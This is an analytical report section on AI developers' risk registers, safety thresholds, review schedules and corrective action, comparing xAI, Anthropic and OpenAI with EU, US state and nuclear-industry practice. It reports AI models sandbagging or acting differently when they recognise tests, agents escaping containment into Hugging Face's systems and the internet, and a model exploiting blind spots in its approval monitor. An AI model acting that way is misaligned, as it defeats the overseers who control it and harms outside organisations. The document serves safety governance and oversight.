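xAI, the company behind the Grok models, went further than most developers in publishing numbers, and later removed them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, had a placeholder where the limit for a virology test should be, "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to an average expert's score of 22.1%. By the end of the year there were two firm limits. In the framework it updated on December 30, xAI (2025) would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

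The first limit applies to a control indicator. It is clear, but the protection it gives depends on details it leaves out. If the test had 100 questions, a model with a true answer rate of 5% would pass about 44% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, xAI would have to fail any model that answered more than one question. People can also reword a forbidden question and try again. If each rewording had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, 20 rewordings would give a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

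The second limit was much weaker, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would meet it. xAI used the test behind this limit, MASK, as an indicator of the risk of losing control of a model. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Honesty is relevant to the risk of losing control, because people supervise a model partly by relying on what it tells them. But lying when a prompt applies pressure is different from hiding a plan, and no published estimate connects a MASK score with a level of risk.

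xAI did not apply the limit consistently either. It set aside the MASK result for one model, Grok Code Fast 1, on the grounds that people would use it mainly for programming. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the limit contained no exception for a model's intended use. The critique adds that xAI did not report whether it had met the limit on restricted questions. A clear number is useful here even though it is a poor measure of the danger, because readers could see that the company had made an exception.

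The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) dropped both numbers. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without specifying them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The company may still have numerical limits internally. It also still measures honesty, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for a newer model in the family, has a section on a modified MASK test. But without a published limit, readers cannot tell which score would have stopped the release.

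### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly that their results no longer show which is more capable. Cybench is close to saturation. The best score was about 93% in July 2026, so even a model much better at hacking could score only about seven points higher. ICAO advises organisations to consider dropping indicators that keep returning the same value, such as 0% or 100%.

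Before a test saturates, developers should introduce a harder one and run both on the same models to find which score on the new test matches the old trigger. The EU Code encourages this by requiring at least one measurable tier above the model's present level. Developers who have let a test saturate without a replacement should assume that the model has passed the critical level until other evidence shows otherwise, because a score near 100% doesn't measure how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

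### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it tools, better instructions and more computing time. If testers do this badly, the score will be too low, and adding more tasks will make it more precise but still too low. If attackers' tools let a model complete tasks twice as long as it manages in the developer's tests, the developer would have to lower a 14-hour alert level to 7 hours to get the same warning.

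Campos and colleagues want tests to produce an upper estimate of what a model can do. They say testers should put in at least as much effort as the likely attackers, and independent experts should check the method and run their own tests. The developer should also repeat the tests at fixed intervals after training ends, since new tools can improve a finished model. Google DeepMind similarly tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that outsiders would put much more effort into using its models than its own staff do, so it also considers how much the models have sped up its own work. That evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but a company can collect it only after its staff start using the model.

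### Models that recognise tests

xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model may behave differently, intentionally or not, if it can tell that it is in a test. A model might refuse every dangerous request in an artificial exercise and then help a real user, or perform below its true ability. This is worse than ordinary measurement error because the bias could grow as models become more capable, and a fixed margin below the critical level would not keep up.

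xAI is working on more realistic tests, and it monitors how Grok behaves in public on the social network X. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests but finds a dangerous tendency only after people have access to the model. It is therefore a better control when the developer first releases the model to a small group. Google DeepMind takes a different approach and treats the ability itself as a warning. One of its tracked levels covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from its own internal use.

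Campos and colleagues expect that capability tests will eventually stop being enough. A developer would then need positive evidence that a capable model is safe, perhaps from examining its internal workings. They suggest the share of a model's components that researchers can explain accurately as a possible control indicator. In early 2025 they knew of no method that gave strong assurance for large language models, so a trigger that depended on such a method would have required the developer to stop.

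### Thresholds too vague to cross

If a threshold refers only to "sufficient" help or "severe" harm, a developer can always argue that its model has not reached it. Two experts who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether the model had crossed Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks. The Code addresses this problem by requiring measurable tiers. For each trigger, the entry should name the test, the score, the testing conditions and the person who declares that the threshold has been crossed. It should also keep the description in words, which explains what the score is supposed to represent and helps staff choose a new test when the old one fails.

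Developers can reasonably object to relying entirely on a score, because tests can be wrong in either direction and an expert may notice a danger that no test covers. An expert's concern should therefore be enough to start a review when the score is below the trigger, but nobody should be able to cancel a review when the score is above it. Reviewers can still conclude that the alarm was false. Under this rule, xAI could have decided that a programming model's MASK score didn't matter, but only after a recorded review.

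### Optimising for the indicator

Once a product's release depends on a test score, staff have a reason to improve the score. A team could train a model to refuse the exact kinds of questions used in a test of restricted biology. The model would then answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the test questions but still answer slightly different ones. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers who fix each problem found in testing will gradually fit the safeguards to the test.

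Aviation has long experience with similar problems. ICAO notes that a target for the number of safety reports can discourage reporting if the aim is to stay below it, or encourage trivial reports if the aim is to reach it. Managers may also relax after meeting a target. ICAO recommends rewarding overall improvement instead of reaching a single number, and choosing useful indicators over those that are merely easy to measure.

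An AI developer can keep some of its test questions secret from the teams that train the model and build its filters, and replace them regularly. The EU Code similarly bars companies from training their models on the questions or answers from independent evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. It also requires companies to report the limits of their safeguards, and gives the example that training on examples of bad behaviour can make future instances harder to identify. This complicates any trigger based on behaviour, because the number of bad answers would fall whether the training had worked or had only taught the model to hide them. A second indicator that the training did not target, such as the rate of misuse found among real users, can help the risk owner tell which has happened.

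## Scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events

Indicators help only if someone checks them, and a risk can change in ways that no indicator measures. A developer therefore needs scheduled reviews as well as reviews prompted by events such as a crossed alert level, a serious incident or a new model. Scheduled reviews catch changes that are slow or that nobody noticed, and reviews prompted by events let the developer reassess a risk before the next scheduled date.

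### Entries, models and frameworks

A review can cover one entry in the register, one model's risk assessment or the whole safety framework. If the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards in the example entry rises from 35% to 45%, the residual risk rises to 0.9% a year and the risk owner has to revise the entry. Because the risk is still within the 1% tolerance, the model's assessment may need only a correction. The framework needs no change unless nobody was responsible for measuring that share.

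| Subject | Reviewer | Schedule | Reasons to review sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | The risk owner, with a check by the executive who monitors risk | Every three months for severe risks, yearly for the rest | An indicator reaches its alert level, or a safeguard fails |
| One model's risk assessment | Specialist staff, with approval from senior executives | Every six months | The model, its tools or its use changes materially |
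| The safety framework | A board committee, with help from auditors | Every year | An incident or a new way of building models makes the framework inadequate |

The review intervals for models and frameworks follow the EU Code. The Code does not require a risk register, so it sets no interval for reviewing entries. The three-month interval for entries is a suggestion, and it matches the one two US states chose for reports on internal use. The board's role also comes from the Code. The European Commission describes a board committee that oversees risk management and a separate person, such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether risk management is adequate.

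### Reviews under the EU Code

Under Measure 1.2, companies run lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points they choose. A company might run automated hacking tests every month, whenever the computing power used for training doubles, and before giving all its staff access to the model. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standard for evaluations. The company considers the results alongside incident reports and findings from monitoring the model after release, then decides whether to look more closely. It must carry out a full assessment before releasing the model and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an update.

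The most useful provision for a register, in Measure 7.2, requires a company's report on a model to justify accepting the risks and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example entry, these conditions would include more than half of misuse attempts getting past the safeguards, or experts raising their estimate of the inherent risk above 2.9%. The conditions are harder to dismiss later because the company writes them down before it has a product to defend.

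If one of the conditions is met, the company has grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6. Other grounds include further training, new tools, new uses, and better test methods that cast doubt on the original results. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving a similar model from another company.

The deadline depends on whether the company caused the change. A company that gives its model a new tool must finish the assessment before customers get that version, but one that learns that criminals have defeated its filters only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time". Some flexibility is sensible in the second case because the company did not choose the date, but a fixed number of days would be easier to enforce. The company must give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming an update.

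Measure 7.6 also requires a company to update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The exemption for unchanged models is the weakest, because a risk can grow while the model stays the same. The company would still have to act if it had grounds to believe that its justification had failed, but it would not have to look for such grounds by any set date.

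Under Measure 1.3, a company assesses its whole framework every 12 months, counting from a model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. In each assessment, the company judges adequacy by considering how it expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. It judges adherence by listing each departure from the framework and the reason for it, and it plans how to prevent further ones. Any update to the framework must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

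### California and New York

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's frontier AI law, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it if appropriate. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer also chooses which events prompt an update, but must describe its criteria in the framework. If a yearly review leads to no change, the developer has nothing to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed the framework carefully and found no problems or did not review it at all.

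New York's RAISE Act has the same yearly review and 30-day rule. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Duty | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner on stated grounds | At least yearly | At least yearly |
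| Give notice of a changed framework | To the AI Office within five business days | To the public within 30 days, if the change is material | To the public within 30 days, if the change is material |
| Report on a model | Before release, then every six months for the most capable models and whenever the justification fails | On releasing a new or substantially modified model | On releasing a new or substantially modified model |
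| Report on internal use | No separate report | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state accepts |

The laws differ mainly in the last row. In California, a developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state of it in writing. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the final RAISE Act, requires the state office to agree first. A developer would therefore need consent to report once a year in New York, whereas California, to object, would have to argue that a year was unreasonable.

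Both states require developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this sets a schedule for reporting but not for assessment, so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter might have nothing to send. A developer's framework, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, can close this gap. A promise there to assess every quarter would be binding, because both laws require developers to comply with their own frameworks.

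### The schedules developers set themselves

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy also calls for a separate analysis between reports if Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

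Specialist staff draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then approve it and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Each report also reviews how safeguards have changed and whether past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

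The published reports have been on time, though only just. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026 under a version of the policy that took effect on February 24. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the second came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. It was therefore published less than six months after the policy took effect and exactly 30 days after the period it covered ended. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

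Outside reviews take even longer. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20, 97 days after the coverage date. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

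Google DeepMind ties its testing to the pace of progress. This adapts better than a fixed interval but gives outsiders no deadline for judging whether a test is late. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026, though it may have reviewed the framework and kept it. California's law now requires both companies to review their frameworks at least once a year.

### Average delays

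If a developer reviews a risk once a year and the risk changes at a random time, an average of six months will pass before anyone considers the change. With quarterly reviews, the average is 1.5 months.

If the developer keeps the annual review but adds event triggers that catch 80% of changes within two weeks, or about half a month, the other 20% still wait an average of six months for the annual review. The average wait across all changes is then at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 months.

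| System | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 6 months | 12 months |
| Quarterly review | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Annual review with event triggers | 1.6 months | 12 months |
| Quarterly review with event triggers | 0.7 months | 3 months |

Adding event triggers to the annual review shortens the average wait almost as much as moving to quarterly reviews, and probably takes much less work when little is changing. But with annual reviews and triggers, one change in ten still waits more than six months, while with quarterly reviews none waits more than three. The average wait also depends heavily on how many changes the triggers catch. If they caught only half, the average wait with annual reviews would be about 3.3 months.

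The calculation assumes that the missed changes are no worse than the others, but they may well be worse, because an undetected fault can do harm for longer. This is the main reason to keep scheduled reviews even if the triggers seem to work.

A review prompted by an event should not postpone the next scheduled review. If an incident led the developer to review its cyberattack entry in month 11, and staff then postponed the scheduled review of the whole register until 12 months after that, a change to another risk could go unnoticed for almost two years.

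### A filter that was off for eleven months

Scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events both missed a fault at Anthropic for most of a year. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and alert logging. About 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models through these platforms.

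The fault disabled the logs, so there would have been no alerts whether or not anyone misused the model, and a trigger based on the number of alerts could not have caught it. Anthropic discovered the fault only after publishing its scheduled report in February 2026. A reviewer can find this kind of fault by sending harmless test requests through every route to the model and checking that the filters block them, rather than only reading the existing records.

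Anthropic later had a model search the stored exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate testing. People read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to low but not negligible, partly because finding one fault made it think others were more likely. That inference was right because the fault was evidence about how well Anthropic could detect failures in its safeguards, even though the absence of harm was reassuring about those contractors.

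A second incident shows that an event trigger can prompt a quick response, but only after the developer learns of the event. In April 2026, some contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was not public, outside their assigned tasks. Anthropic dealt with the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside report, but the access had already been open for weeks.

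### When frequent review becomes routine

The usual objection to frequent reviews is that they become a ritual, as Drummond saw happen with registers, and owners confirm old figures without checking them. Frequent deadlines can also leave too little time for good tests.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed that its latest set had been three days late, and said the extra time had let its teams get better performance out of the models. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. However, this is one company's account of its own missed deadline, and a three-day delay does not show that the company needed three more months.

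A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer. If reviews happen every T months and each has a probability p of finding a hidden change, the average wait is:

average wait = T ÷ p − T ÷ 2

If each quarterly review finds half of the hidden changes, a change stays hidden for 4.5 months on average. The average is the same for six-monthly reviews that each find 80%. Halving the number of reviews would therefore be worthwhile only if each review became much better at finding changes. If quarterly reviews already found 70%, the average would be 2.8 months, and even six-monthly reviews that found every change would be slower, at three months.

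A developer can also save time by reviewing less severe risks less often. Suppose a register has 200 entries and each takes three hours to review properly. Reviewing them all quarterly would take 2,400 hours a year, while reviewing the 20 most severe quarterly and the other 180 yearly would take 780. To keep reviews from becoming a formality, each risk's owner should record what new evidence they examined, and someone else should occasionally repeat a measurement. If a year of reviews has changed no entries in a fast-moving area such as hacking, an auditor should ask why.

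### Internal models that change between releases

Reviews tied to releases work badly for models that a company uses only internally. The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a review tied to its release would never have happened.

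Anthropic's policy covers internal models in its Risk Reports if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. But the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts only when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater. If Anthropic took 40 days from the start of internal use to decide this, the public would wait up to 70 days for the analysis. Starting the deadline on the first day of internal use would remove the extra 40 days.

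Small updates to an internal model can add up, just as small gains between releases do, so the developer should compare each update with the last version it fully assessed. The developer could also require a new assessment after a set amount of additional training or a set rise in a test score.

Reviews on fixed dates protect less as progress speeds up. In the hacking example, the length of the tasks that a model can complete doubles every four months, so it grows about 2.8-fold between six-monthly reviews. If it doubled every two months, it would grow eightfold, and the developer would need quarterly reviews to keep the growth between reviews at 2.8-fold. Such a speed-up is realistic, since METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*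 (2026).

Under Anthropic's policy, a threshold is met when the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. On November 10, between scheduled Risk Reports, the company disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, and explains that Anthropic based the decision it disclosed in the filing on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

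The case fits poorly into reviews of individual models, because Anthropic's finding was about the speed of its research and the 30-day rule in version 3.4 concerns a model already in internal use. On November 5, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, had promised an analysis of that speed in the coming weeks, including where Anthropic stood against its policy. The finding would be of more immediate use in a register, where entries record the rate of progress used to set each alert level. If the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from four months to two, the 14-hour alert level would have to drop to 5 hours, and the owner would need to make that change without waiting for the next Risk Report.

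## Corrective action after a trigger is crossed

An owner can lower an alert level in a few minutes, but responding after a model crosses it can take months and delay a product. The developer should therefore decide on the response while nobody has a release date to protect. The register entry should name the action, its owner and a deadline. The action should remove the cause of the problem, and the entry should stay open until someone has confirmed that it did.

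The third condition is the easiest to neglect. Suppose criminals get past the filters in the example entry by splitting a forbidden request over several messages. If the filters read each message on its own, engineers could improve the next test result by blocking the wording the criminals used, but the weakness would remain and someone would soon find another wording.

### Nuclear power's corrective action programmes

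US nuclear plants have had to meet similar requirements since 1970. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 50 requires them to promptly identify and correct any "condition adverse to quality", such as a failure, a defect or a departure from specifications. If the condition is significant, the plant must also determine its cause, act to prevent a repeat, document all of this and report it to management. The rule doesn't specify deadlines in days or the job titles of those responsible, so each plant sets these in its own corrective action programme.

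Suppose an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant fails to start in a monthly test. The generator would power safety equipment if the plant lost outside electricity. The operator files a report before the shift ends. The shift manager declares the generator out of service, and the plant's licence then gives the crew a fixed time, often 72 hours, to restore it or begin shutting down the reactor. Mechanics find a stuck relay (an electrical switch), replace it, and have the generator running the next day.

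The report stays open, however. A committee of managers rates the failure as significant and gives an engineer 30 days to explain it. She learns that the relay was 20 years old, that its manufacturer advised replacement after 12, and that nobody had put this in the maintenance schedule. She then looks for the same relay elsewhere and finds six more, two of them in the other emergency generator. The maintenance manager has to replace all six by a set date and correct the schedule. Six months later, someone who did none of this work confirms that the relays are new and that staff are following the schedule. The plant then closes the report. If it had closed the report after the first repair, both generators might have failed in a real emergency.

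These programmes can fail too, usually because staff keep treating symptoms. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers spent years cleaning up boric acid deposits and changing clogged filters. In 2002 they discovered that acid leaking from the reactor vessel had eaten a large cavity in its steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure.

An AI developer can copy the procedure more easily than it can diagnose why a trigger was crossed. A relay has a known design and expected life, but researchers often cannot explain why a model learned to do something. While the cause remains unknown, the developer should keep any temporary restriction in place and leave the risk register entry open.

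### Actions open to an AI developer

| Action, from mildest to most severe | When it may be enough |
|---|---|
| Repeat or extend a test | The alarm may be false |
| Repair or add a safeguard | The risk stays within tolerance during the work |
| Restrict access to some features or customers | Only some uses or users make the risk too high |
| Hold back a new model, or withdraw a released one | No restriction brings the risk from customers within tolerance |
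| Stop staff and automated agents from using the model | The danger also arises inside the company |
| Pause training | Training is itself dangerous, or would produce a model the company cannot control or protect |
| Abandon the model | Nobody can find or remove the cause |

Measure 4.2 of the EU Code covers most of this range. Companies that sign the voluntary Code commit to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they commit to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The same commitments apply if a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so crossing an alert level can trigger them before a model reaches the critical level.

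The measure sets no deadline and leaves the choice of action to the company, which also wrote the criteria for what is acceptable. The rule from Campos and colleagues gives the developer less discretion. The mapping in the entry fixes in advance how strong the safeguards must be, and the developer must stop development if it cannot make them that strong. In the example entry, a model that completed 70% of the hacking tasks would need safeguards that let through no more than 20% of misuse attempts. If the best available safeguards let through 28%, the residual risk would be 1.4% a year, and the developer would have to stop.

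Stopping development seems excessive if the only danger is misuse by customers, since a developer can prevent that by not releasing the model. It makes more sense if the model might be stolen or might escape during training. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its April 2025 framework. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

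### Completing the example entry

The actions below would replace the brief plan in the example entry. The deadlines are invented, like its other figures.

| Trigger | Action | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model completes 42 of 100 hacking tasks | Build safeguards that let no more than 20% of misuse attempts past | Head of product | Plan in two weeks, safeguards in six months |
| 42 of 100 test attempts get past the safeguards | Limit advanced security features to a short list of vetted customers, then find and repair the weakness | Head of product | One day for the limit, 30 days for the repair |
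| The residual risk stays above 1% a year despite the limit | Withdraw the model | Chief executive, on the chief risk officer's advice | The same day |
| A new model passes 50% before the stronger safeguards are ready | Hold back the model, and pause training of stronger ones unless they are secure against theft and escape | Head of research | Immediately |

Suppose the share of attempts that get past the safeguards rises from 35% to 60%, which raises the residual risk from 0.7% to 1.2% a year. If limiting access to a short list of customers halves the chance that a capable criminal group tries to use the model, from 20% to 10%, the inherent risk falls to 1.0% and the residual risk to 0.6%. The developer is back within its tolerance in a day, but it hasn't repaired the safeguards. It could easily close the entry at this point, then lift the limit a few months later because customers had complained.

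The repair therefore needs its own deadline. Without the limit, a risk of 1.2% instead of 0.7% would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of an attack over 30 days, but about 0.46 over eleven months. Missing the deadline should also have a fixed consequence, as it does for the diesel generator. If the head of product has not finished the repair in 30 days, the developer could switch off the features for everyone until it is done.

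To close the entry, a tester who did not build the filter could run two new sets of 100 attempts, a month apart, and require fewer than 42 to succeed in each set. A filter that let half of all attempts through on average would pass both tests only about one time in 500.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Under a nuclear plant's corrective action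 programme, the June 27 sighting would count as a repeat, which is itself a reason to look for the cause.

After the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

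OpenAI had written down only the second of these as a trigger. Its framework required safeguards during development of a Critical model, and called for a halt to further development until the company had specified them. The breach crossed no threshold because the thresholds describe what a model can do, and the breach was a failure to contain one. OpenAI acknowledged the gap when it announced that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

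Work resumed gradually. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran model-written code, and moved safety research to the new environments first to minimize its delay. On August 18, many Astra workloads and the largest planned training run were still paused.

The most useful change was a new rule about alerts. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". On June 27, before this rule existed, staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate once the 30 minutes are up, though OpenAI's wording is a little softer. OpenAI has a separate target of raising the alert within 30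 minutes, so an agent could have an hour before anyone stops it. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the model activity it monitors.

OpenAI's *Safety alignment long horizon models* describes another case, in which a model could work for long periods and find blind spots in the system that approved its actions. The company paused internal use, rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, and turned the observed failures into new tests. Adding these tests resembles the last step of the nuclear programme, though they work better as a closing check if the engineers who made the repair have not seen all of them.

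### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case was based on the assumption that this could not happen. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

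OpenAI had therefore written down the assumption that failed, but it seems to have chosen most of its response after it failed. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The incident suggests that a safety case should also list, next to each assumption, what must stop if that assumption proves false.

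While the pause was still in force, OpenAI published its conditions for resuming training. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, and then attack its own system to look for others. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in this search, OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave models some limited connection to the internet. OpenAI patched its software, tightened its network and informed the vendors. It also abandoned the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

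Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that work restarted on October 1, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had also been reviewing what its models had done elsewhere, and it notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. On October 22, two groups that test AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These findings would have been more useful before October 1, but they do not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, because a determined search of any large network will probably find something.

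The emergency stop also needed correcting because it failed during the incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project building its own stop.

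By November 18, OpenAI had turned much of this into a standing process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The post is vaguer about who has to approve these decisions, saying that the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel on the framework, "may" review them.

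Outsiders could carry out the final check. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR, examine its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but the agreed assessment covers a single large training run. Nobody outside the company is responsible for confirming that it removed the causes of the summer's incidents.

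### Anthropic's stronger safeguards and weaker promises

Anthropic's response in May 2025 resembled the nuclear model more at the start than at the end. Its policy already required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, it had not established that the model had this ability but could no longer rule it out. It therefore activated the protections, including filters on weapons-related exchanges and stronger defences against theft.

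Anthropic did not check thoroughly afterwards. The fault that left contractors' platforms without filters for 11 months began that same month. Anthropic would probably have found it at the start if it had tested every route to the model before declaring the protections active.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

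Nine months later, Anthropic nonetheless postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic had decided to require more safety than it then had. He promised to extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

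The delay is evidence that a company can pause on its own despite competition, although six weeks is short and Anthropic chose the timing. It is weaker than the old promise in another way, because Amodei did not say what result in January would count as satisfactory, so outsiders will know when training starts but not how to judge whether it should have.

### Rewriting a trigger

A developer close to a trigger can also avoid the corrective action by changing the trigger. On May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its stronger protections, it issued a new version of its policy, which is listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version no longer required security that could stop sophisticated insiders. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since few companies could reliably stop a skilled employee from stealing a model, but Anthropic lowered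 it just before having to meet it.

OpenAI's case looks different so far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its framework. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The changes it had announced by August 18 mostly made the rules stricter, and it continued to apply the old framework in September. A new framework could still raise the threshold, which would be easy to miss among the stricter rules.

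The case for allowing such changes is that developers wrote their first triggers with very little evidence. When Anthropic introduced its February 2026 policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of experience. A developer that kept a bad threshold for consistency could spend months on a harmless ability while neglecting a dangerous one. Developers also learn most when a model is close to a threshold, because they test it hardest then. Suspicious timing alone therefore does not show that a change was made in bad faith.

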